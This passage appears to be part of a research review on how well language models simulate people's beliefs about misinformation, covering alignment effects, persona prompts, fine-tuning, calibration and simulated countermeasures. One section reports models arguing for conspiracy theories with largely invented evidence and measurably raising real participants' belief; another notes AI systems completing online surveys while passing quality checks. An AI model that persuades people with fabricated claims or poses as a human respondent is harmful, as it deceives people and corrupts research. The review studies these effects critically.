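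The researchers explain this by the different incentives in each stage of training. In pretraining, a model is penalised heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so it learns to cover the whole range of what they write. Preference training rewards it for settling on a highly rated answer. The researchers estimate that alignment training directly improved the average score by 6.46 points, probably by making models better at following instructions, but lowered it by 1.74 points by making their predictions less varied.

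If the same pattern holds for misinformation, alignment training should make simulations more accurate for claims that nearly everyone rejects, but less accurate for the climate claims used by Choi and colleagues, which divided participants. However, Hu and colleagues read the original models' probabilities directly but asked the aligned models to write out percentages, so some of the difference between the models may come from the method. Most misinformation simulations also collect a single answer from each character, which could lose more variety than collecting percentages.

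*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the variety of answers to 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without using personas. It sorted ten answers to each question into groups of similar answers. Qwen3-14B's answers formed an average of 9.3 groups per question before alignment training and 3.6 afterwards. The sorting relied on shared pairs of words, so two answers with the same meaning could fall into different groups, and the loss of variety in what the answers claimed may have been smaller than the drop in the number of groups.

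### Playing a conspiracy believer

Hu and colleagues' data include a survey of conspiracy beliefs, on which even the best models did extremely badly. They suggest that alignment training is responsible, but they report this result only for the five best models overall, not for the pairs. The same models also struggled to predict how funny people find jokes, which a preference for truth doesn't obviously explain. GPT-4.1 did unusually well on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so a model can still simulate at least some unpopular views after alignment training.

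*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) tested four open models on statements from psychological questionnaires about conspiracy thinking, such as the claim that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. Demographic personas moved the answers towards the middle of the five-point scale. When the prompt instead listed some of the character's conspiracy beliefs, average agreement with the conspiracy statements rose above 4.5. The models did not refuse these prompts, although they often refuse openly racist content.

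A version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards agreed with conspiracy statements more than the ordinary version did, even without a persona. This suggests that the safeguards account for some of the ordinary model's scepticism, although removing them does not undo all alignment training.

Corso and colleagues had no real believers to compare with the simulated ones, so the simulated believers' strong agreement may not be realistic. The simulated believers also agreed slightly more than before with statements favouring open-minded thinking, whereas people who believe in conspiracies tend to be less open-minded in their thinking.

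Models also seem to refuse openly sinister content more readily than subtler conspiracy material. In *ConspirED* (2025), GPT-4o deflected only 10.3% of requests to paraphrase conspiracy texts, mainly those involving the most sinister texts. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portrayed fictional characters less convincingly the less moral the characters were, and did worst with traits such as deceitfulness. Most people who believe a false claim are sincere, so this weakness may matter more for simulating the minority who share headlines they know to be false.

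### Socially desirable answers

People often give survey answers that make them look good, and language models do something similar. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) found that this bias shifted GPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) tested four models in April 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini. Each model answered four health questionnaires as a random member of the public, either one question at a time or with all the questions visible. Showing the whole questionnaire at once led to significantly more socially desirable answers in 14 of 16 comparisons. For example, GPT-4o mini's average anxiety score fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out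 of 21.

This shift made GPT-4o mini more realistic, because the average in the general population is about 3. A desirable answer is a problem only if the people being simulated would have answered differently. O'Malley also notes that the longer prompt could have changed the answers in other ways, such as by encouraging a more clinical style. Neither study compared models before and after alignment training, so neither shows that the training causes the bias.

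Some answers to misinformation surveys also make people look good, such as claiming never to share a story without checking it. Peng and colleagues showed their digital twins the whole survey at once, which might make simulated respondents sound more careful than asking each question separately, as Choi and colleagues did. Researchers could test this by running the same survey both ways.

### Political lean

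Weeber and colleagues cite Faulborn and colleagues' finding that models with only pretraining were often fairly neutral politically, while aligned models leaned further left on economic and cultural questions. They also cite evidence that pretraining text already reflects political orientations, so alignment training may not be the only cause of models' political leanings.

The progressive shift that DAPLab found with richer personas may arise partly because a language model often writes the extra details. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as a model wrote more of the persona. One simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won, predicted a Democratic sweep. The same skew could affect studies like Ma and colleagues', in which GPT-3.5 wrote the characters' life stories.

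Building personas only from real information may not solve the problem, because Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which were built from people's own answers, still preferred liberal posts. None of this evidence about personas distinguishes the effects of alignment training from those of pretraining.

A simulation's political lean could go unnoticed if the set of headlines is politically balanced. Suppose people give an average rating of 2.2 both to false claims that favour conservatives and to false claims that favour liberals. A left-leaning simulation might rate the first kind 1.9 and the second 2.5. Its overall average would still be 2.2, but it would underestimate belief in the claims that favour conservatives and overestimate belief in those that favour liberals.

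### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Some models now resist instructions to promote falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

Standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory.

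In a later experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the models had instructions to argue for the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in participants' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
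| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. This shows that developers can build a capable model that rarely promotes conspiracy theories, but the results from the other three models show that ordinary safeguards often allow such promotion.

These results do not show which model would simulate believers best. Predicting a believer's survey answer does not require misleading anyone, so GPT-5.2 might do it well even if it refuses to try to mislead a real person by arguing for a conspiracy theory.

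The two tasks also call for different answers, because a persuader makes the best case it can, while a believer may have doubts, or no argument beyond having heard the claim somewhere. The participants who talked to a version of GPT-4o without safeguards began with an average belief of 55 out of 100. To simulate them, a model would have to express that uncertainty without promoting or debunking the theory. It would also have to make some characters more convinced than others, in the same proportions as the participants.

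### Can a model be truthful and still play a believer?

GPT-5.2's resistance is safer for people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, but if it carries over into role play, it will make simulated people too sceptical. Researchers and developers may therefore want a model to respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. Listing a few conspiracy beliefs in a prompt produced a convincing believer, which is useful for studying belief, but Corso and colleagues worry that people running influence campaigns could use such prompts too.

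The conflict would largely disappear if a model could keep its own answers separate from a character's beliefs. A novelist who knows that celery juice doesn't cure high blood pressure can still write a character who thinks it does. Alignment training would then only have to make the model truthful when it isn't playing a character.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) offers some support for this idea. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to test whether that activity still distinguished true statements from false ones. With only a persona prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, but its internal representation of truth changed little. The probe also gave higher scores to false claims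 the character would have believed than to false claims the character would have rejected. The researchers acknowledge that probes may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

The model did not stay in character very reliably, even after further training on 300 answers written in the role. When told that many experts disagreed, it maintained the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. Real believers might be much more stubborn, in which case a simulation like this would make corrections look more effective than they are.

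Researchers could get better evidence by asking an aligned model to rate new false claims as itself, as people who doubt such claims and as people who believe them, then comparing the last two sets of ratings with those of real people. These invented averages on the four-point accuracy scale show what the results might look like.

| Whose view the model gives | Real people | Model that keeps the views separate | Model that mixes them |
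|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | – | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Doubters' | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Believers' | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Both models are equally truthful when answering as themselves, but only the first simulates believers correctly. Researchers would also need to test each model as it was before alignment training. If the second model already rated the claims 2.2 when playing believers at that stage, the error would have come from pretraining.

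## Can belief data, fine-tuning or human calibration close the gap?

Researchers have tried to make simulated people more realistic by adding beliefs to the persona prompt, training models on people's answers, and correcting the simulated results with a small human sample. Adding beliefs has not clearly helped. Training brings the overall pattern of answers closer to the human one, but can miss much of the variety in people's answers. Correcting the results with a human sample can remove the error in an average, but a study still needs nearly as many participants unless the simulated answers already closely track those of individual people.

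### Adding beliefs to the prompt

People tend to accept false claims that fit what they already believe, so a model might learn more from someone's beliefs than from their age and sex. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this on American data in *BELIEFSIM*. They grouped the beliefs that psychologists have linked to misinformation susceptibility into seven categories and matched these with 126 questions from the World Values Survey.

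| Category | What one of the survey questions asks |
|---|---|
| Worldview and identity | How proud people are of their country |
| Trust in sources of knowledge | Whether science makes the world better or worse off |
| Thinking style | Whether people have trouble deciding which moral rules to follow |
| Conspiracy mentality | How many people in the media are corrupt |
| Morals and values | Whether claiming benefits without being entitled to them is justifiable |
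| Emotion | How satisfied people are with their lives |
| Mental shortcuts | How often people use newspapers, television and radio for news |

The survey answers came from people other than those the models simulated. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer in a demographic group, such as American women, and put it in the prompt for every simulated person in that group. They separately compared men with women, people aged 35 or under with people aged 60 or over, rural with urban residents, and people who had finished high school with those who had not.

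Two datasets supplied the human judgements. In PANDORA, 318 people each judged three rumours about news events. In MIST, from *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023), 409 people judged 100 headlines. The 56 true headlines came from reliable outlets, and the 44 false ones were generated with GPT-2, an early language model. Seven models, including Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-8B and Grok-4-Fast, predicted whether each person would call a claim true or false. Some prompts also included two of that person's judgements of other claims.

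Borah and colleagues report that adding demographics and typical beliefs raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6% on PANDORA and from 88.9% to 90.9% on MIST. Adding demographics alone made predictions worse on both. They conclude that people's beliefs may be more predictive than their demographics.

However, the typical beliefs were based only on demographic group, so every woman received the same ones. They also differed little between groups. Men and women had the same most common answer to 88% of the questions, and rural and urban residents to 90%. For age and education, the figure was lower, at about 75%. Any improvement in the predictions from adding these beliefs therefore did not come from giving the models each person's own beliefs.

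### Do the gains hold up?

The reported scores use whichever belief category gave the highest accuracy, which makes the gains look larger than they are. On PANDORA, the seven categories scored between 55.2% and 59.0%, averaging 56.7%, so choosing the best one afterwards added 2.2 points. On MIST, choosing the best category added 3.6 points to an average of 76.2%. All seven MIST categories scored below the 88.9% reported for prompts with no information about the person, although these scores may come from a different selection of runs.

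One category can come out ahead by chance alone. If seven equally useful categories were each tested on 318 separate judgements, the best would beat the average by nearly four points. The effect is probably smaller here, because all the categories were tested on the same people and claims. Choosing the best category using half of the participants and measuring its accuracy on the other half would remove this effect.

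The researchers also left out some runs as outliers. Their detailed results for the seven models give much smaller gains. These are the averages:

| Information about the person | PANDORA | MIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 83.3% |
| Demographics | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Two of the person's own judgements | 56.3% | 79.3% |
| The group's typical beliefs | 56.8% | 82.9% |
| Typical beliefs and demographics | 57.1% | 84.1% |

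Adding demographics and typical beliefs improved these averages by 1.5 points on PANDORA and 0.7 on MIST. With 318 judgements, 1.5 points is about five more correct predictions. The reported PANDORA average of 65.6% is higher than the best single model's score of 64.8%. Adding demographics alone lowered the averages only slightly, by less than a point on each dataset.

Accuracy means little without a simple baseline for comparison, such as the score from always predicting the most common answer. Borah and colleagues do not report this baseline. They also do not report how many of the PANDORA judgements were "true", so readers cannot calculate it for PANDORA. If 60% of those judgements were "false", a program that always answered "false" would beat the models' average accuracy in every row of the table.

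Maertens and colleagues selected 20 of the 100 headlines for the final version of MIST, and participants judged an average of 15.71 of these correctly. Always giving the correct answer would therefore match participants' judgements of these headlines 79% of the time.

This makes the highest MIST score hard to believe. Given typical beliefs and demographics, Qwen2.5-14B supposedly matched 97.7% of people's judgements, although it received the same prompt for everyone in a group. If most participants were right about each of the 20 headlines, such a model could score at most about 96%, even with complete agreement on the other 80.

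Some of the scores may measure agreement with the facts instead of with people. Borah and colleagues also report how often each model judged the claims correctly when the prompt described nobody. In 11 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, this figure is identical, to two decimal places, to how often the model matched participants when given no information about them. Two different measures would hardly ever coincide so often. Either someone copied one set of results into the other, or the models were scored against the wrong set of answers. Until the researchers resolve this, we can't tell from this study how much belief data helps.

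### Why did group beliefs beat a person's own judgements?

Borah and colleagues suggest that the typical beliefs of a large group are a steadier guide than two of a person's own judgements, which give too little information and may have nothing to do with the new claim.

The comparison favoured group beliefs, because only they could use the best of seven categories. On PANDORA, group beliefs led by half a point on average across seven models, but only because DeepSeek-7B's accuracy fell to 41.3% with people's own judgements. Without that model, people's own judgements led by 1.3 points. On MIST, group beliefs led by 3.5 points. But if MIST scores measure agreement with the facts, the lower score with people's own judgements might only mean that the model had begun to copy a person's mistakes, as a good simulation should.

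Scoring only yes-or-no predictions can also hide useful information. Suppose half of the participants are gullible and believe 40% of false headlines, and the other half are sceptical and believe 10%. A model that makes perfect use of two earlier judgements would reach these predictions:

| Earlier false headlines the person believed | Chance of believing the next one | Best yes-or-no prediction |
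|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19% | Does not believe it |
| One | 32% | Does not believe it |
| Both | 38% | Does not believe it |

The earlier judgements double the estimated chance of belief but never change the prediction, so accuracy doesn't improve. Scoring the predicted probabilities would show the difference.

### Swapping the demographics

Borah and colleagues also tested whether models rely on stereotypes. They changed one fact about a person, such as "male" to "female", kept the claim the same, and counted how often the prediction changed. With only demographics in the prompt, changing the person's education level altered 32% of Llama-3-8B's predictions but less than 1% of Mistral-7B's.

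Education may affect what people believe, so a changed prediction is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers repeated the test on claims that both groups had judged alike, where knowing a person's group could not improve the prediction. Changing the stated education still altered a third of Llama-3-8B's predictions and a quarter of DeepSeek-7B's, while four other models never changed theirs. This education test seems to have included only 36 cases. Mistral-7B never changed its answer, although it mentioned education in its explanations of all 36.

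In a third test, the researchers removed 70% of the belief statements and checked whether demographics could make up for the loss. Adding demographics helped some models, including Qwen2.5-14B, and made others perform worse.

### Training models on people's answers

To fine-tune a model on human answers, researchers give it examples that each contain a description of a person, a question and that person's real answer. In the usual method, the penalty for each example is

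penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the real answer)

Suppose 70% of people with the same profile call a claim false and 30% call it true. The average penalty during fine-tuning is lowest when the model gives those answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, so in principle fine-tuning teaches the model how much similar people disagree. To reproduce that disagreement, the researcher still has to draw answers at random according to those probabilities.

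Borah and colleagues fine-tuned three models in two stages. They first trained a small added component on how demographic groups answer the World Values Survey, then trained a second component on about 33,000 examples to predict people's judgements of claims. The table compares this with ordinary one-stage fine-tuning.

| Training | Held-out PANDORA and MIST judgements | A second MIST sample |
|---|---|---|
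| One stage | 74–76% | 65–72% |
| Two stages | 79% | 88–92% |

The second sample contained new people, but the researchers acknowledge that its headlines came from the same pool as the training headlines. A model could have done well by learning the usual answer to each headline, without learning anything about who believes it. After two-stage training, swapping demographics changed almost no predictions. Borah and colleagues count this as a reduction in stereotyping, but a model that ignored the person would produce the same result.

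Larger studies have tested whether fine-tuning transfers to new experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on some of the experiments and tested it on others. The distribution of its answers was 26% closer to the human one than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

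Fine-tuning helped more when the training data included part of the same experiment. Training on some of an experiment's conditions improved predictions for the remaining conditions by 71%. Training on as little as 10% of an experiment's data reduced the error for new participants by 13%. A researcher who has tested several warnings about false news on real people could use this approach to screen similar ones. But these figures measure how well the model's answers match people's answers in each condition, and Li and Ji found that such a match does not guarantee accurate treatment effects.

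Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less varied. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on answers to 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries and tested them on six other questions. Tulu 3 70B was the most accurate. A spread of 1 in the table would mean its answers varied as much as people's.

| Method | Answers predicted exactly | Spread |
|---|---|---|
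| Tulu 3 70B before survey training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B after survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Always the most common answer to the question | 52.6% | 0 |
| Always the most common answer in that country | 63.2% | 0 |

Training raised the model from below the first simple baseline to about five points above it. The country baseline was higher still, but it used the test answers. The trained model lost the most variety for Nigeria, where it kept only 11% of the human spread.

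Ziaei trained this model to prefer one answer over another, which may explain why it did not learn the full range. Drawing its answers at random barely increased the spread. The ordinary training method, applied to the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, reduced the spread only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68, and raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9%. A third method rewarded Qwen for matching the human distribution, but it reduced the spread to 0.21.

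*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that training models on as few as 30 human observations brought the distribution of their answers much closer to the human one. But none of the trained models reliably reproduced the regression coefficients of the original experiment, so a researcher could still draw the wrong conclusions from them about what predicts people's answers. In the mega-study of digital twins, neither newer models nor fine-tuning significantly helped.

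### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Researchers can measure the model's error and subtract it instead of trying to improve the model. This correction may be very important, since Ziaei cites work by Krsteski and colleagues in which relying on simulated answers alone biased population estimates by 24% to 86%.

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a researcher wants to know how accurate Americans think a false claim is, on average.

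1. Simulate a large number of people (N) from real profiles and average their answers.
2. Ask a small random sample (n) of real people from the same population.
3. Simulate these people too, and subtract each person's simulated answer from the real one. The average difference is the estimated error.
4. Add this difference to the average from the large simulation.

If y is a real answer and f a simulated one, then

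corrected average = (sum of the N simulated answers) / N + (sum of the n differences y − f) / n

For example, 10,000 simulated people give the claim an average of 2.6 on the four-point scale. The 200 real people give it 2.1, and their simulated counterparts give it 2.5. The estimated error is 2.1 − 2.5 = −0.4, so the corrected average is 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2. This is slightly higher than the real sample's average because the 200 counterparts scored 0.1 lower than the simulated population, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly fewer credulous people than usual.

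The correction works even if the model is badly biased, because the bias appears in both terms and cancels out. Whether it saves participants depends on its variance, a measure of how much the result would change from one sample to another:

variance of the corrected average = Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be large enough for the first term almost to vanish. Simply averaging the real answers would give a variance of Var(y) / n. The simulation therefore saves participants only if the differences between real and simulated answers vary less than the real answers do. With a large N, this happens when the correlation r between real and simulated answers is high enough:

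r > SD(f) / (2 × SD(y))

If the standard deviation (SD) is 1.0 for people and 0.6 for the simulation, r must be above 0.3. Below that, the researcher would get a more precise result by ignoring the simulation.

A refined version multiplies all the simulated answers by a weight, which is small when the simulation is poor. With the best weight and a very large simulation, the number of real participants needed falls by a proportion of r². The next table shows how many real people alone would match the precision of 200 real people combined with 10,000 simulated ones.

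| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Simple correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 177 people | 208 people |
| 0.5 | 261 people | 265 people |
| 0.7 | 379 people | 385 people |

Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they represented. At that level, 10,000 simulated people add at most as much information as eight more real people, and the simple correction loses as much as dropping 23 of the 200 real people would. At a correlation of 0.7, the simulation nearly doubles the effective size of the real sample. Calibration is therefore most useful when a simulation ranks people well but gets the average wrong, and so far simulations of misinformation judgements have seldom ranked people well.

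*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal threshold for how many real people a researcher needs. The number depends on the question, including the response rate, how much the answers vary and which subgroup the researcher wants to study. A correction calculated mainly from young city dwellers may be wrong for older people in rural areas. To correct a treatment effect, the researcher needs real people in both the treatment and control groups.

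*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes a way to use simulated answers to a question that nobody has yet put to real people. It measures the simulation's error on earlier questions, in this case 33 ratings from a 2016 American election survey, and applies the results to ratings from 2020. This requires the errors on old and new questions to be alike, which is doubtful for misinformation because a model may have been trained on fact-checks of the old claims but not of the new ones.

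Correcting the totals for each question does not make the individual simulated people realistic. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether simulated people give the same combinations of answers as real ones. Under its main settings, every model did worse than a method that drew each answer independently, as if a person's opinions were unrelated. Calibrating the totals let the models beat that method, but not a standard statistical model that accounts for how answers are related.

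### Checking a simulation with little human data

Researchers can find some faults before they recruit many participants. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and applies them to nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini. The models answered as a man, a woman or an average person, and rated on a six-point scale how harmful 160 claims might be to particular groups.

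The first check is logical consistency. If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, the average for everyone can't be 5. The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and prompt. The "average person" rating fell between the ratings for men and women on at least 80% of the claims in only 12 combinations. A stricter test required one fixed mixture of men and women to explain all the averages within a topic, and 19 of the 96 combinations passed.

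Models that show almost no gender difference can easily fail this check because of errors that hardly matter. For example, a model fails if its averages are 3.00 for men, 3.02 for women and 3.05 overall.

The second check compares the simulation with expectations drawn from experts or a small survey. Men and women should agree about a harmless statement such as "A circle is round", but differ over claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. The GPT-3.5 versions tended to exaggerate gender differences, while the newer models tended to erase real ones.

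Fine-tuning one version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet the expectations on every topic tested. But its score on the weaker consistency test fell from 44% with ordinary persona prompts to 19%. A simulation that passed both checks would lack some obvious faults but could still be inaccurate.

Repeating a simulation may not reveal its errors, because it can make the same mistakes every time. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr (2026) ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, using ChatGPT, Qwen, Gemini and human participants recruited through Prolific. Their research centre summarises the results in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026).

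The simplest method, which generated simulated people in batches from a single prompt, had a consistency score of 0.59 across the survey waves. Creating a varied set of characters first and then expanding it into a larger sample raised the score to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for real people. This made the simulation much more repeatable but did far less to make it resemble people, since agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly all conditions. The survey was about food, but the consistent scores that Ma and colleagues obtained with GPT-4 also do not, by themselves, show that the model responds as people do.

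### When the human sample contains AI answers

All these corrections and comparisons assume that the human survey answers came from people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI system can complete online surveys and pass nearly all the usual quality checks. Nobody knows how often this happens in real studies. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which about a third of participants on Prolific said they had used AI for open-ended questions, which is different from having AI complete a whole survey.

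AI-completed surveys would make a simulation look better than it is, because some of the answers used to check it would also come from language models. In the calibration example, suppose AI completed 20 of the 200 surveys and gave the claim an average of 2.5, while the 180 real people gave it 2.1. The sample average would rise to 2.14, and the estimated error would shrink from −0.40 to −0.36. The corrected result would be 2.24 instead of 2.20. This shift is small, but a larger sample with the same proportion of AI answers would not reduce it.

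Researchers can avoid this by using data collected before chatbots became common, but the model's training data may already include those older claims. New data avoids that problem, but researchers still need to be sure who answered, for example by supervising participants in person. That would remove much of the saving that made simulation attractive.

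## What can go wrong when interventions are tested on simulated people?

Researchers already use simulated people to compare ways of fighting misinformation, and some of these studies give practical advice, such as which accounts a platform should block. Few have checked whether the remedies affect real people the same way. If the simulation is wrong, a platform or health agency could pay for a remedy that doesn't work or drop one that does.

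### Countermeasures on simulated networks

In *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play about 300 connected characters with different ages, sexes and personalities. The best-connected character received a false political story, and each character the story reached decided once whether to pass it on. The researchers used three kinds of network: one with random connections, one in which a few characters have very many connections (scale-free), and one made of tight clusters with few links between them.

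Asking characters to add a comment when they shared the story made no significant difference. Announcing that the story was false, once 10% of the characters had received it, reduced forwarding in the random and clustered networks but not in the scale-free one. Blocking well-connected characters who were extraverted or open-minded reduced forwarding in all three.

Li and colleagues did not compare their results with human behaviour. The blocking result is still plausible, because removing the best-connected accounts slows almost anything that spreads through a network. The evidence for comments is much weaker. This countermeasure was meant to make people think before they share, but even without it, the prompt asked for the character's opinion of the story before asking whether to share it. The comparison condition therefore already included much of the reflection being tested.

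*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) gave 204 human participants a feed of true and false posts and had GPT-4o simulate each person's responses to it. The real and simulated participants did not differ significantly in their average numbers of likes and comments, but the real ones shared slightly more. The researchers conclude that the simulation models individual engagement accurately, but these tests compared only averages. The human participants also saw no fact-checks, so the comparison can't show whether simulated people react realistically to fact-checks.

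The researchers then built a simulated social network and compared three kinds of fact-checking with no fact-checking. In the first, a separate language model checked posts and removed those it confidently judged false. In the second, users wrote and rated notes on misleading posts, as they do on X. The third combined the two. Liu and colleagues report that every kind of fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation, but their own counts often show an increase. The table shows the total shares, likes and comments that false posts received.

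| Fact-checking | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 12 | 38 |
| Separate checker | 736 | 374 | 349 |
| Users' notes | 125 | 35 | 0 |
| Both | 395 | 249 | 12 |

With a separate checker, engagement with false posts rose in all three models. Some of the comments may have been rebuttals, but GPT-4o's shares of false posts also rose, from 2 to 31. The researchers emphasise that the gap between engagement with true and false posts widened, but nine out of ten posts were true, so anything that makes the characters more active will usually widen that gap.

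Without fact-checking, the GPT-4o characters shared the 50 false posts only twice in total, so there was almost no sharing for an intervention to prevent. False news did not spread more than true news in the simulation, although it has in studies of real social networks. Liu and colleagues think safety training may be one reason.

### Debunking messages that no reader has rated

A fact-checker might hope to persuade more people by writing a different correction for each type of reader. In *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) took short verdicts on 933 false claims from the British fact-checking site Full Fact and had Qwen3-32B rewrite each one for 32 personality types, one for each combination of high and low scores on the Big Five traits. Three models then played readers of each type and rated how persuasive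 the verdicts were, from 1 to 7: Qwen3-32B itself, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

On average, all three models gave the highest ratings to verdicts written for the reader's own personality and the lowest to the original verdicts. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that no people rated the verdicts and call for tests with human participants.

The original verdicts' lower ratings could also partly reflect a preference for text written by AI, which language models tend to have, because the originals came from Full Fact. The researchers mention this preference but argue that it doesn't matter because all the personalised verdicts came from a model. The personalised verdicts could also draw on the full fact-checking article, and many were longer than the originals. A fairer comparison would include a version that Qwen3-32B had rewritten for general readers.

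Comparing verdicts written for different personalities avoids this problem, since Qwen3-32B wrote them all. The advantage of a matching personality was much less consistent than the advantage over the originals. Depending on the model, the matching verdict received the top score in 69% to 89% of cases, but this includes ties, which are common on a seven-point scale, so a model that gave every verdict a 6 would reach 100%.

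Even if the judges clearly preferred matching verdicts, the evidence would be circular. If language models share a stereotype of what agreeable people like to read, one model can write text that fits the stereotype and another can rate it highly, whether or not agreeable people like it. Using models from several companies as judges helps only if their stereotypes differ.

Personalised persuasion has had mixed results in experiments with people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which tailoring adverts to openness made them work better, but tailoring them to neuroticism did not. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a small study of debates, giving a model a list of someone's demographics and personality traits did not make it more persuasive.

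### How simulated people change their minds

Most interventions are meant to change what people believe or do, so it matters whether models can simulate that change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their view again on a five-point scale, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

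Six models then simulated each participant: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt included the person's demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and original view, and the same comments.

With this information, only Llama's average prediction differed significantly from the human average, but the errors for individual people were large. GPT-5-mini's average was only 0.01 points from the human one, but its prediction for a given person was typically off by 0.82 points. Gemini had the smallest typical error, at 0.64 points. Some models also predicted too high on one topic and too low on another, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

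Pohl and colleagues found three biases. Simulated people took neutral positions too often, and most models produced too few strong opinions. Simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people did, but the changes were usually smaller. Their rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to those of the people they represented, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

A simulation that replaces rare large changes in belief with frequent small ones can match a correction's average effect but get the number of people it convinces wrong. Suppose ten real people rate their agreement with a false claim 4 out of 5, then read a correction. Two of them drop to 2 and the other eight don't move. In a simulation, four drop to 3 and six don't move. The average falls by 0.4 in both cases, but the correction convinced two real people that the claim was false and no simulated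 ones. Large shifts do happen in real debunking experiments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 16% of participants who heard GPT-4o argue against a conspiracy theory changed their belief by at least 40 points out of 100.

Despite the low correlations for the rankings, models may still be able to pick the message that works best on average. People disagreed a great deal about which comments were convincing, while each model gave similar rankings whichever person it was playing. Even a model that knew the most popular comment would therefore often be wrong about an individual.

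The person's original view was essential for predicting their final one. When the models had to infer it from the rest of the profile, they produced too many neutral answers, and all six then got the final views significantly wrong. Someone who starts at "strongly agree" can only stay there or move down, so an error in the starting view limits every later answer. Removing the demographics and personality traits had no consistent effect in the three models tested this way.

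In a simulated network, the final view from one round becomes the starting view for the next, so errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. Suppose a model's error moves every opinion 10% closer to neutral in each round. The change would be hard to notice after one round, but after 20 rounds opinions would be only 12% as far from neutral as at the start (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An intervention meant to reduce polarisation would then seem to have worked even if it did nothing.

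These topics are matters of opinion, and people may change their minds differently about false claims. But a misinformation simulation also needs accurate starting beliefs, which are harder to obtain for a new rumour.

### What trials with people have found

A simulation of a misinformation remedy should reproduce the effect researchers found when they tested that remedy on people. Accuracy nudges typically have a modest effect. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The nudges reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group, as in a fall from 40% to 36%.

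Other teams have found smaller effects. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated an experiment on COVID-19 headlines and found no significant effect among the first 701 participants, then a small one after expanding the sample to 1,583.

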